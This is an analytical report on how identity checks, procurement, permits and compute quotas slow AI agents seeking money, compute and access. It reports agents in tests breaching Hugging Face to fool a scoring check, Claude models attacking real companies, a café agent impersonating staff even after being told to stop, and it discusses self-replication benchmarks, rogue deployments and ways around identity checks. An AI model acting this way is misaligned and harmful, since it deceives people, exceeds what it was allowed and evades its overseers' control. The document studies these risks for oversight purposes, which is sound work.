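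Most of these banks still allow read-only access through approved data services, which let an agent see a balance but not make a payment. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, suggested this as a compromise, while arguing that banks should support agents their customers have authorised. Read-only access is enough for an agent that prepares a budget, but one that has to pay a supplier must either use another service or ask the customer to make the payment. Outside banking, Amazon, Delta and Yelp have also moved to block third-party agents.

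### Know your agent

A bank cannot easily tell an agent from a customer when both use the same password. Proposals called "know your agent" would give the agent a separate identity linked to the person or company responsible for it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a firm should establish before dealing with an agent: who operates it, which legal person is responsible for it, what software it runs, which accounts it may use and how much it may transfer. The firm should also be able to trace each action to an instruction and withdraw the agent's authority.

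These checks continue after the account is open. An ordinary customer's passport remains good evidence of identity for years, but an assessment of an agent may no longer be accurate a month later, because the operator can replace its model overnight or connect the agent to new tools.

Several companies sell parts of such a scheme. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Idira, which the security company Palo Alto Networks launched in May 2026. Idira keeps an inventory of an organisation's agents, gives each one credentials for a single task and revokes them when the task ends. Entrust, an identity technology company, launched a programme in July to develop verifiable identities for agents and the people they act for.

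With such a credential, a supplier could instantly check that an agent belongs to the shop. But the credential would not show whether the shop owner had allowed the agent to order 500 chairs, or who pays if she had not. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves these questions to contracts, and proposes writing the terms in a form that software can evaluate. If the parties agreed on such terms beforehand, the supplier wouldn't have to telephone the owner about each order.

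Know-your-agent software can also add approval steps. In the system that *KYA* (2026) describes, an outside party can recommend a change to an agent's permissions. The recommendation takes effect only if it has a valid signature, has not expired and makes the permissions stricter. By default, the operator must also approve it, so an operator who is away would delay a useful restriction. This description comes from the system's developers.

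All of these schemes assume that someone is responsible for the agent. They could lead a bank to give agents limited access instead of blocking them, which would help agents whose operators are willing to identify themselves. An agent acting without its operator's consent would have a harder time opening accounts if more providers asked for such a credential.

### Tests of agents without a sponsor

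An agent could also try to obtain resources under a false identity. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests for this ability as part of its work on loss of control. Its benchmark, RepliBench, divides self-replication into smaller tasks, including buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a know-your-customer check.

When AISI introduced the benchmark in 2025, it tested five leading models and found that they could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, showed rapid improvement on the benchmark as a whole. On a set of 11 tasks, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

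The 60% is an average over tasks that also include copying a model to other machines and keeping it running there, so it isn't the success rate for identity checks alone. The best models did better at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining computing power and money) than at the later ones.

AISI warned that success on these tasks does not guarantee success in the real world, and judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions at that time. The benchmark's identity check was a simple system built for testing. A real provider may also screen the applicant, send doubtful cases to staff and monitor activity on the account afterwards.

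A real attempt would also require an agent to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of five steps, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. Retrying could raise that figure, but a failed identity check can alert the provider, and shared fraud records can make later applications harder.

As of late October 2026, no post title on AISI's blog announces a newer RepliBench result. However, AISI disclosed an incident in 2026 that happened on the live internet. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that agents in a cybersecurity test created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. One agent used several fake GitHub accounts and contacted real people.

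Scientific American explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, and that some of its prompts were misconfigured. The tests therefore don't show how often a normally deployed agent would behave this way. They show that agents can open accounts with providers that require little more than a working email address, although sign-up checks had kept the AI Village agents off several forums the year before. The tests don't show that an agent can pass a bank's identity check.

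The agents also left behind accounts that later agents could reuse, so one successful sign-up can let many agents skip the same sign-up checks until somebody finds and closes the account. AISI would have had a better chance of stopping the agents early with a purpose-built system for monitoring the test in real time, but it had none.

### Identity rules for cloud computing

The models in the 2025 test had less difficulty renting computers than passing an identity check. Legal requirements differ in a similar way, since banks must verify their customers but most cloud providers have no comparable general duty.

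In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting duty came from President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The proposal had not become binding by the end of 2025.

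Even if the rule had come into force, it would have had a limited effect on agents. It targeted foreign customers, so an agent using an American operator's existing account would not have triggered full verification. But a provider would first have had to find out which of its customers were foreign, and that might have meant asking all of them more questions.

European Union anti-money-laundering law requires certain businesses to verify their customers, including banks and cryptocurrency firms but not cloud providers. China goes further, and its Cybersecurity Law requires real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration.

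Cloud providers still have their own reasons to check customers, since thieves use stolen cards and spammers rent servers. They commonly ask for a payment method and a phone number, which software can check in seconds. Many also let new accounts use few or none of the most powerful chips, and an employee may have to approve a higher limit. A customer can therefore rent a small server almost immediately, but may have to go through a review and sign a purchase contract to rent a large cluster.

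### People as go-betweens

An agent that cannot pass a check itself can hire someone who can. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened where agents could hire people, using software to post tasks and pay for them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed two weeks after the site opened. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than 90% of the tasks allowed remote work.

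Of the 303 tasks, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels (software connections rather than the website). A person can write a script that uses these channels, so the figure doesn't show that AI agents decided to post the tasks. Some automated programs also work through an ordinary browser, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting, but it is not a lower bound on posting by autonomous AI. The busiest account on an agent channel posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests that a program posted them but doesn't show who set its goal.

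Two researchers classified the tasks independently and found six kinds of abuse: credential fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, circumvention of authentication, and referral fraud. The six groups contain about 35 tasks, but a later part of the paper gives a total of 51 abusive tasks, so the abusive share is between about 12% and 17%. People using the ordinary website posted some of the abusive tasks.

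An agent without a passport can hire a worker who has one, so an identity check that would have stopped the agent may only delay it until one of many possible workers accepts the job. The provider then has a real person on record who may not know whom the account serves. That person could face the legal consequences, and so has a reason to decline if the request looks suspicious. In many listings, workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters or their accounts as human, including all the programmatic ones.

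There is much less evidence that such hiring works. One of the researchers applied for a harmless task and completed it as part of the application, but was never accepted or paid. Workers who have the same experience will probably start responding more slowly.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger sample of 779 listings, collected on 31 May 2026 and nearly all from RentAHuman. Employers asked workers to prove their identity in 30.9% of the listings and to use or verify an account in 24.4%. These figures don't measure attempts to get around identity checks, because the study did not separate proof that a worker had done the job from the job itself, and an employer may have good reasons to want to know who did the work.

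Platform labels linked only 72 of the 779 listings to an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. YeckehZaare also found two similar marketplaces nearly empty. Agents can therefore advertise for human help at almost no cost, but these figures don't show whether or how quickly they get it.

The marketplace can also screen posted tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple filtering rules on their 303 tasks and flagged 52, of which 51 were abusive by their own classification. They tested the rules on the same tasks they had studied, so the rules would probably perform worse on new ones. They also note that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the filters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a harder problem. Several tasks may each look harmless but be dangerous in combination, and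 a reviewer who sees only one would have no reason to refuse it.

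## Procurement, contracts and permits

An identity check establishes who the customer is, but a large purchase also requires the customer's organisation to approve the spending and both sides to agree on terms. More people take part in the decision as the price rises, so larger purchases tend to take longer.

### From request to service

Suppose the shop's wholesaler wants to buy a stock service for all its customers, at $200,000 a year. An AI agent in the purchasing department can compare suppliers and draft the request in an hour. The table shows the steps after that, with invented waits in working days.

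| Stage | Who must agree | Type of gate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Budget approval | Department head and finance director | All-of | 5 |
| Security, privacy and legal review | One specialist for each | All-of | 15 |
| Supplier registration | Purchasing office | One approver | 4 |
| Negotiation | Both companies | All-of | 12 |
| Signature | An authorised person at each company | All-of | 3 |
| Start of service | Supplier | One approver | 5 |

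If each stage starts after the previous one ends, the waits add up to 44 working days. The negotiation can run during the reviews, and so can supplier registration, in which the purchasing office records the supplier's tax and bank details. Overlapping the stages this way saves 16 days and brings the total down to 28. By comparison, an employee might spend 30 hours on the forms and drafts, so an agent that does them in an hour saves almost four working days.

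The security specialist asks what happens if someone breaks into the supplier's systems, the privacy specialist asks what customer data the supplier will hold, and the lawyer asks who pays if the service fails. Any of these reviewers can refuse, even if the others are satisfied. An agent can answer a questionnaire in minutes, but it can't supply an independent security audit if the supplier has never had one.

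Payment terms move part of the wait from the buyer to the seller. If the contract allows 30 days to pay, the buyer can use the service immediately while the seller waits for the money. Sellers often refuse such terms to new customers or check their credit first. An agent that sells services to companies can therefore finish a job in an afternoon and be paid a month or more later.

### How the wait grows with size

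Governments publish better records of purchasing times than companies do. The US government measures procurement administrative lead time, the period from the first request for offers to the award of the contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found a median of about a month for Defense Department awards in 2022. In an earlier audit of 129 contracts related to weapon systems, it found times ranging from less than a month to more than four years. These figures exclude delivery and the months an agency may spend securing a budget and deciding what it needs.

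The size of a purchase matters partly because purchasing rules have thresholds. A US federal employee with a government purchase card can generally buy up to $15,000 of goods without seeking competing offers. For large competitive purchases, the law by default requires an agency to publish a notice 15 days before it requests offers, then give suppliers at least 30 days to reply. Even an agency that wrote its request and judged the offers instantly would need 45 days, though commercial products can qualify for shorter periods. The median is below 45 days, probably because many awards are orders under existing contracts, which need no new public notice.

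Under European Union rules, suppliers in an open competition above the EU's thresholds normally get at least 30 days to submit electronic bids. After choosing a winner, the authority usually has to wait at least ten more days before signing, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision. Together, the two periods normally take at least 40 days.

Private companies set their own approval thresholds. A manager may approve $5,000 alone, while $200,000 needs the finance director and $5 million needs the board. If the board meets once a month, a proposal waits about 15 days on average for the next meeting. Splitting a large purchase into small ones would avoid the higher approvals, so companies and governments commonly forbid it and add related purchases together.

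### Renting AI processors

In the market for computing power, the cost of a purchase varies widely with its size. At an assumed $3 per hour for each AI processor, using one processor for ten hours costs $30, while using 512 processors for a year costs about $13.5 million.

| Purchase | Who must agree | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small server, paid by card | Usually software | Opening the account |
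| Higher quota of AI processors | Software or the provider's staff | Review of the request, then scarce processors |
| Block of processors booked in advance | The buyer's finance department, if the sum is large | The next free dates |
| Reserved cluster under contract | Both companies' managers, lawyers and finance staff | Reviews, negotiation and installation |

An agent can rent a small server without new approval if it already has an account and a card with enough left on its limit. For more powerful machines, it may need a higher quota, which is the maximum number of processors of one type that an account may run. At Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, software approves some small increases. Support staff review larger requests, which can take days, and may grant them in full or in part, or refuse them. Quotas usually apply to one region, so an approval for Virginia doesn't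 cover Frankfurt.

A higher quota lets a customer request more processors, but Amazon and Google both warn that it doesn't guarantee any will be free. An agent may therefore wait for an employee to approve its quota request, then wait again for another customer to release the machines. Trying several regions can shorten the second wait, because any region with free processors will do.

Amazon also sells blocks of processor time lasting up to six months, which customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. The customer picks the dates and pays in advance, so there's no contract to negotiate. But the customer can't cancel, so few finance departments would let an agent commit a large sum without approval.

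A customer who wants a cluster under a long contract has to go through the whole purchasing process. The supplier has to judge whether the customer will still be able to pay in two years, and may want a deposit. The customer's lawyers want compensation if the machines fail. If the supplier hasn't installed the processors yet, the customer also has to wait for construction and delivery. An agent can avoid most of this if it only needs computing power for a short experiment. Training a large model is hard to do with small purchases, because the processors must work together in one place.

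### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents with real money, has taken agents through many of these steps. In 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, the founders gave Luna a corporate card, internet access and up to $100,000 to create and stock the shop.

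Within five minutes of starting, the agent had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, written a job description, uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to verify the business and published the ads. That was faster than usual for Indeed, which tells employers that most posts go live within 24 to 48 hours, after a review. The incorporation papers may have helped, but Andon Labs doesn't explain the difference in its account.

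The five minutes began after the slowest steps were over. Andon Labs already existed as a company, had a card and had signed a three-year lease. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the term, nearly three times what the agent could spend. The lease needed a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said people helped with the lease and that the agent sometimes struggled with permits.

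Ordinary service contracts were much easier. The agent arranged internet access, rubbish collection and a security system. It also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them after the job. These suppliers accept small customers on standard terms, so there was little to negotiate. The remaining delays arose mostly because someone had to be there. The agent booked an early Sunday delivery of the internet router without checking whether its human contact was free. SFist reports that it also forgot to schedule staff for opening day, which needed only one of its two employees, but persuaded one to come in at the last minute.

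The shop's agent also needs internal approval for some decisions. It told Sherwood News that it takes major capital spending, policy changes and new opening hours to a board for sign-off. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote for Andon Market, the agent lists orders it approved alone that week, including tinned seafood, greeting cards and art on consignment. It also says that it turned to the board when a checkout tool broke, and that some suppliers never replied.

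The agent's account of its authority is weak evidence, because it also told NBC News that it had signed the lease. But it describes an ordinary division, in which small, reversible purchases go ahead without a person's approval and decisions that could commit the company for years require it.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second business, a café in Stockholm, faced more official steps. The company signed the lease and gave it to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona turned the lease into a prioritized task list. The critical tasks included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit by a deadline.

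The deposit was about 60% of the café's original budget, which Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, puts at just over $21,000. The agent also obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, signed up for electricity and internet, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Published accounts give dates for only some of these events, which is enough to establish the order of the work and the waits but not how many days each took.

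| Time | Agent's work | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent started | None | Andon Labs and the landlord signed the lease |
| On receiving the lease | Analysed it and wrote the task list | Nothing |
| Within days | Posted jobs, read résumés and scheduled interviews | Applicants had to apply and attend |
| During the set-up period | Prepared applications and arranged supplies | Food registration, landlord approvals and other permits |
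| 18 April 2026 | Café in operation | Baristas, customers and deliveries |
| First two weeks of trading | Ordered stock and managed staff by message | Suppliers' daily deadlines |

The opening date comes from Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). The agent worked for a few short periods in this sequence, but without the missing dates we cannot tell how much sooner the café could have opened if every office had answered at once.

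The outdoor seating permit shows how an agent can lengthen its own wait. The agent applied through a police website with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison (2026) criticised this as a waste of police time and, as with the AI Village emails, wanted a person to approve such actions first. That approval would have added a wait inside Andon Labs, but someone who had seen the street could have corrected the sketch before it went to the police.

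The agent could apply only because the permit website didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals. If it had, an employee would have had to log in. Adding that requirement to the login page could stop agents from applying for the permit themselves, even though it has no bearing on whether tables on the pavement are safe.

The agent signed its emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it used another colleague's name. It is unclear from the reports whether the replies came sooner. Swedish municipalities must also assess whether an applicant for this kind of licence is suitable, and they normally have up to four months to decide a complete application.

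Once the café was open, the agent was often the one running late. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times in two weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten separate orders with another supplier in 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the agent lost track of earlier orders once they had dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

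The two businesses are demonstrations by Andon Labs, a company that sells its expertise in testing agents, and its staff stepped in where needed. Co-founder Lukas Petersson nevertheless described them as having no human decision-makers, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. That description fits the daily ordering and hiring, but people chose the premises, signed the leases, formally employed the staff and could overrule the agent. The café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, so it met at least one set of official requirements under an agent's management.

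### What faster institutions could change

A permit office could use software to check a sketch for missing measurements as soon as an agent uploads it, instead of returning an incomplete sketch days later. A purchasing department could approve standard contracts from known suppliers in advance and have its lawyers review only unusual terms.

Speeding up one reviewer may still save little time. If software cut the wholesaler's security review from 15 days to five, the purchase would take 25 working days instead of 28, because the 12-day negotiation would become the longest of the overlapping steps. To save much more, the wholesaler would also have to shorten the negotiation, for example by accepting the supplier's standard terms.

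Some decisions also require judgement about competing interests. An official deciding whether to allow café tables on a pavement has to weigh the café's income against noise for neighbours and space for wheelchairs. Software can assemble the evidence and suggest an answer, but people who lose from the decision may want someone they can question or take to court. A city could replace that judgement with a fixed, published rule, such as a minimum width of free pavement, and let software approve every application that meets it. Decisions would be faster, but the rule would sometimes allow tables where they cause trouble.

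Liability slows signatures for a similar reason. A company that authorises an agent to accept contracts up to a certain value bears the loss if the agent agrees to bad terms. Better agents would make higher limits more attractive. The café's ten orders in two days suggest that a limit on each order is not enough, since many small commitments can add up to a large total.

Food registration, like Google's two-week app test, can involve a fixed wait. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that Swedish cafés must register before opening or face sanctions. The Finnish Food Authority requires registration at least four weeks before a café starts operating. An agent that filed in Finland on its first morning could hire staff within days but would still have to keep the café closed until the four weeks had passed.

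Legislators could shorten mandatory procurement periods if the reasons for them weaken. Thirty days for bids made sense when people had to write them, but suppliers with capable agents may need less. But the ten days that losing bidders get to challenge an award give their managers time to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. Committees can also meet more often or delegate small decisions, though members who have to read and debate proposals need time between meetings.

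Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI could already run a whole vending machine business, and roughly forecast that it could run a retailer like Walmart in about two years and a health care business in about five. Lichtenberg attributes the differences to regulation and unpredictable physical conditions rather than intelligence. The forecast isn't based on data, and two years is a short time to change a large retailer's approval rules, let alone the laws it operates under. A company can move faster within its existing contracts. Once the wholesaler has signed a general agreement with a supplier, its agent can place further orders under that agreement without repeating the security review or the negotiation.

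## Which routes to money, compute and access depend on waiting

An agent that can use its operator's contracts, accounts and passwords skips most of the waits described so far. An agent without them has to apply for each one, find somebody to apply on its behalf, or take what it needs without permission. A ten-hour computing job can start at once on an account the shop already has, or two days later if staff have to check a new application.

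Agents can get money, computing power (compute) and access by five broad routes. They can trade lawfully, rent computers under somebody's identity, use their own developer's or operator's systems, break into other systems, or get people and programs to act for them. Except for the recorded times of real incidents, the shares of time spent waiting given here are only rough, because they come from worked examples with assumed durations.

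### Earning and spending money

Suppose the shop owner has her agent sell simple web pages to other shops. Finding the first customer takes five days, and the payment account opens within the first of them. The agent then builds the page in four hours. The customer takes a day to accept it and pays 30 days later. The money arrives after 36 days and four hours, and 99.5% of that time is waiting. If the customer pays on acceptance, the waiting share is 97%. For a second order from the same customer, also paid on acceptance, the share is 86%, because the agent no longer has to find a buyer.

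Finding a customer is an any-of gate, since any shop that wants a page will do. The agent can write to hundreds of shops, though strangers rarely answered the AI Village agents. The agent can also choose among several payment companies, but the one it picks must accept the owner's identity, her business and the risk, so each application is an all-of gate. After the sale, only the customer can accept the work and pay for it. The agent could avoid the 30-day wait by selling to consumers who pay by card, but those sales would be smaller, so it would need more of them.

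There is little evidence so far that agents can earn much by themselves. In a video about METR's research, the podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. Wiblin presents this as a sign that agents are weak at messy work that calls for judgement, which probably explains most of the result. But the test was also short. An agent that had sold something on 30-day payment terms would have had no income after four days either, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's business was failing or just needed more time.

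An agent can still run a business badly when the slow institutional steps are completed in advance. Andon Labs had already formed a company and leased the premises for its San Francisco shop, but Wiblin says the agent's scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

Spending involves much less waiting than earning. With a card and a budget, an agent can buy software or advertising in minutes, until it reaches a spending limit that only a person can raise. An agent that starts with $5,000 is therefore weeks ahead of an equally capable one that has to earn it.

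### Renting computing power

For a job that needs ten hours on a rented machine, the share of total time spent waiting depends almost entirely on the account. With an existing account and enough credit, the agent starts immediately, so the share is zero. If the agent has to open an account and software approves the application in five minutes, the share is below 1%. If staff take two days to review the application, the share is 83%. With a three-day review of a request for more powerful processors, it would be 88%.

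For a large cluster, the share of time spent waiting is a poor guide to how much the delay matters. The wholesaler's purchase in the earlier example needed 28 working days of approvals and negotiation. If a company spends that long on a contract and then uses the machines for a year, waiting takes up only about a tenth of the whole period. But the company has to wait more than five weeks before it can run anything, so the contract would be useless to an agent that needs the machines this week.

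Renting compute takes only one provider with free machines, but that provider's checks on identity, payment and quota must all succeed. A large contract also needs approvals at both companies. Several small rentals can replace a large one if the work divides into independent pieces, though each rental has its own account, bill and records.

An agent acting alone has no identity to offer, which in AISI's 2025 tests was a bigger obstacle than starting the machines.

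### Whether sellers can keep compute from an agent

People have disagreed for years about how well sellers and governments could stop a runaway agent that has money. In a 2024 online forum exchange, one participant thought it would be hard to stop agents from getting money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The participant also argued that agents doing more work would be easier to detect and shut down.

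Others replied that processors are too widely dispersed for that. They argued that many are untracked and that a country could attract customers by asking fewer questions than its neighbours. One participant said they had just rented three machines, each with eight processors, without any identity check.

Even the leading advocate of the dispersal argument did not expect such agents to get 5% of the world's processors. This participant thought that the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and expected their position to worsen as makers handled newer chips more carefully. Both sides therefore accepted that authorities could limit an agent's scale, but they disagreed about whether anyone could shut such agents down completely.

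Participants estimated that running one copy of a very large model might take between eight and 20 machines with eight processors each. At the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier, that would cost between about $4,600 and $11,500 a day. The $1,984 that the AI Village agents raised in 30 days in 2025 would have paid for about ten hours at the lower rate. These estimates are rough, and smaller models need far less compute, but they suggest that an agent paying for its own compute needs a steady income as well as a willing seller, and earning is the route where waiting takes up most of the time.

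The dispersal argument is more convincing than the policing argument for a few machines, but less convincing for a few thousand. A cluster that large needs a building, a power supply and a seller, who will want to know who will still be paying next year.

Much of the recent concern is about compute that an agent can use without buying it, where rules for sellers have no effect. One participant in the 2024 exchange had already worried that developers would give AI systems wide permissions inside the company with few controls. Wiblin similarly describes AI companies as attractive targets because they hold so much compute.

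### Using the developer's or operator's systems

According to Wiblin, agents working for a company's staff usually inherit the permissions of the employee who runs them, which can include permission to start jobs on cloud machines. METR placed a red-teamer, a researcher who plays the attacker, inside Anthropic for three weeks. He found that an agent could use such permissions to start enough machines for about one copy of an existing frontier model. By the forum's estimates, a very large model would need thousands of dollars' worth of compute a day, but an agent using an employee's permissions would need no customer, identity check or contract.

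METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that agents there could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could not yet have made these deployments highly robust, but expected that to change substantially within months.

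An agent spends almost none of its time waiting for people when its permissions already cover what it is doing. It has to wait for approval when it needs access beyond those permissions. Wiblin reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy of the model. Because both people had to approve, an agent acting through one employee's account would still have to persuade someone else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at several other developers.

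An agent seeking more labour, rather than more copies of itself, could use a model with public weights. It might have to accept a weaker model, though perhaps not for long. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to become about as capable as its own research models soon.

Agents can also use standing access for purposes that the person who granted it never considered. In spring 2026, OpenAI's training agents shared a login to an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and starting to write their own. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because the shared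 login already let them write to the store.

An agent that takes this route can get only as much as its user could. Its jobs leave records with the company it works for, and that company can withdraw everything at once. METR's red-teamer expected an agent that took many unauthorised actions to be caught within days, or at most weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of how fast agents can move without anyone's approval comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers intended to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the agents were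 stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July on a message board they had built without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model never intended for release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

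| Time (UTC) | Event | Did the agents need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board | Nobody gave any |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | It finds a possibly useful dataset on Hugging Face and asks the others for login details | Yes, for the dataset |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent finds working login details exposed on the internet | The details worked at once |
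| Rest of 10 July | Agents try to open accounts and ask for access to private datasets | Yes, with mixed results |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent reads private data on a Hugging Face server | Nobody gave any |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents run their own commands on a server | Nobody gave any |
| Early 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Nobody gave any |
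| 13 July | Hugging Face has locked out the remaining agents | |

The agents tried both the official route and the unauthorised one, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On 10 July, some of their requests for datasets succeeded, others got no answer, and some datasets offered no way to apply. Hugging Face also rejected some agents as bots. Using the exposed login details didn't require waiting in a queue or for a decision.

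The dataset's manual approval requirement may have prompted the search for another way in. The agent that found the dataset on 9 July saw the requirement, then thought of asking whether any other agent had login details. An agent that treats such a requirement as one more obstacle can respond to a delay by looking for an exposed password. Here, the delay did not keep the agents out, and the route they took instead exposed Hugging Face to far more harm than approving one request would have.

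The detour took nearly 45 hours, from finding the closed dataset to first reading private data, and a helpful dataset owner might have answered sooner. But the agents worked throughout and never depended on an answer, so their waiting share was close to zero. They moved much faster once inside. OpenAI says they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

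This effort gained the agents nothing in the test. Many had worked out their flags within hours or days, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags at the start.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the two models involved and they caught it making errors. They also had to reconstruct the times. They put the first command on a server at around 16:00, but an agent's reasoning quoted by OpenAI gives 17:24. These differences don't affect the order of events or the conclusion that the agents needed hours or days rather than weeks.

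### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the breaches in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In each case, it had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

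In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

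Unauthorised entry works as an any-of gate because an agent can try many systems and needs to get into only one. If one system in 3,000 had a weakness that an agent could use, and these weaknesses were independent, an agent trying 9,000 systems would have a 95% chance of finding at least one it could enter. Sending more requests to a single bank would not raise the agent's chance of success comparably. However, the agent has little control over which system it enters, and that system may hold nothing it needs.

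Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a harmful software package on a public registry, which required an account, and opening that account required other accounts. Some of the account checks stopped it, and it tried and failed to raise money to get past one of them. It kept looking until one provider let it register. It needed only one provider to accept it, so the strictness of the others made no difference in the end.

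The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In this case, the account checks delayed the model more than waiting for people or programs to install the package.

These models had a reason to think that nothing was real, so the breaches are weaker evidence of deliberate theft than the raw events suggest. In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. About a month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributed them to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review missed a batch of records containing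 a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says a wider scan found no others as severe.

### Why these cases do not show independent survival

In both companies' tests, the developer supplied the model, the computers and the tools, so none of the agents had to find or pay for somewhere to run. Anthropic says no Claude model tried to copy itself out or deliberately escape from its test.

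The end of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the agents depended on OpenAI's machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. By then the agents had administrator-level access to another company's servers, but activity on the board fell sharply once OpenAI's machines stopped running them.

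An agent running on stolen machines would also have to replace them as their owners noticed. The average number it holds equals the number it takes per day multiplied by the average number of days it keeps each one. If it needs eight machines and loses each after five days, it must take an average of 1.6 machines a day for as long as it runs, and each attempt risks discovery. A paying customer waits only at the start and can then keep the machines for as long as it can pay.

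### Getting people, programs and other agents to act

If an agent writes a request in ten minutes and a willing stranger does the job a day later, waiting takes up 99% of the time. A job that anyone can do is an any-of gate, and hired workers can sometimes pass an identity check that the agent can't. When a particular maintainer has to accept the agent's code, extra requests or pressure may only make them more suspicious. The need for a maintainer's approval still mattered after the agents had entered Hugging Face. On 13 July they opened a draft change to one of its private code repositories, but it was never merged.

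Paying helpers shortens the wait but requires money and leaves a record. A helper may also drop out, ask questions or go to the police. An agent that depends on people therefore has to keep persuading them, which it would not have to do if it had a password.

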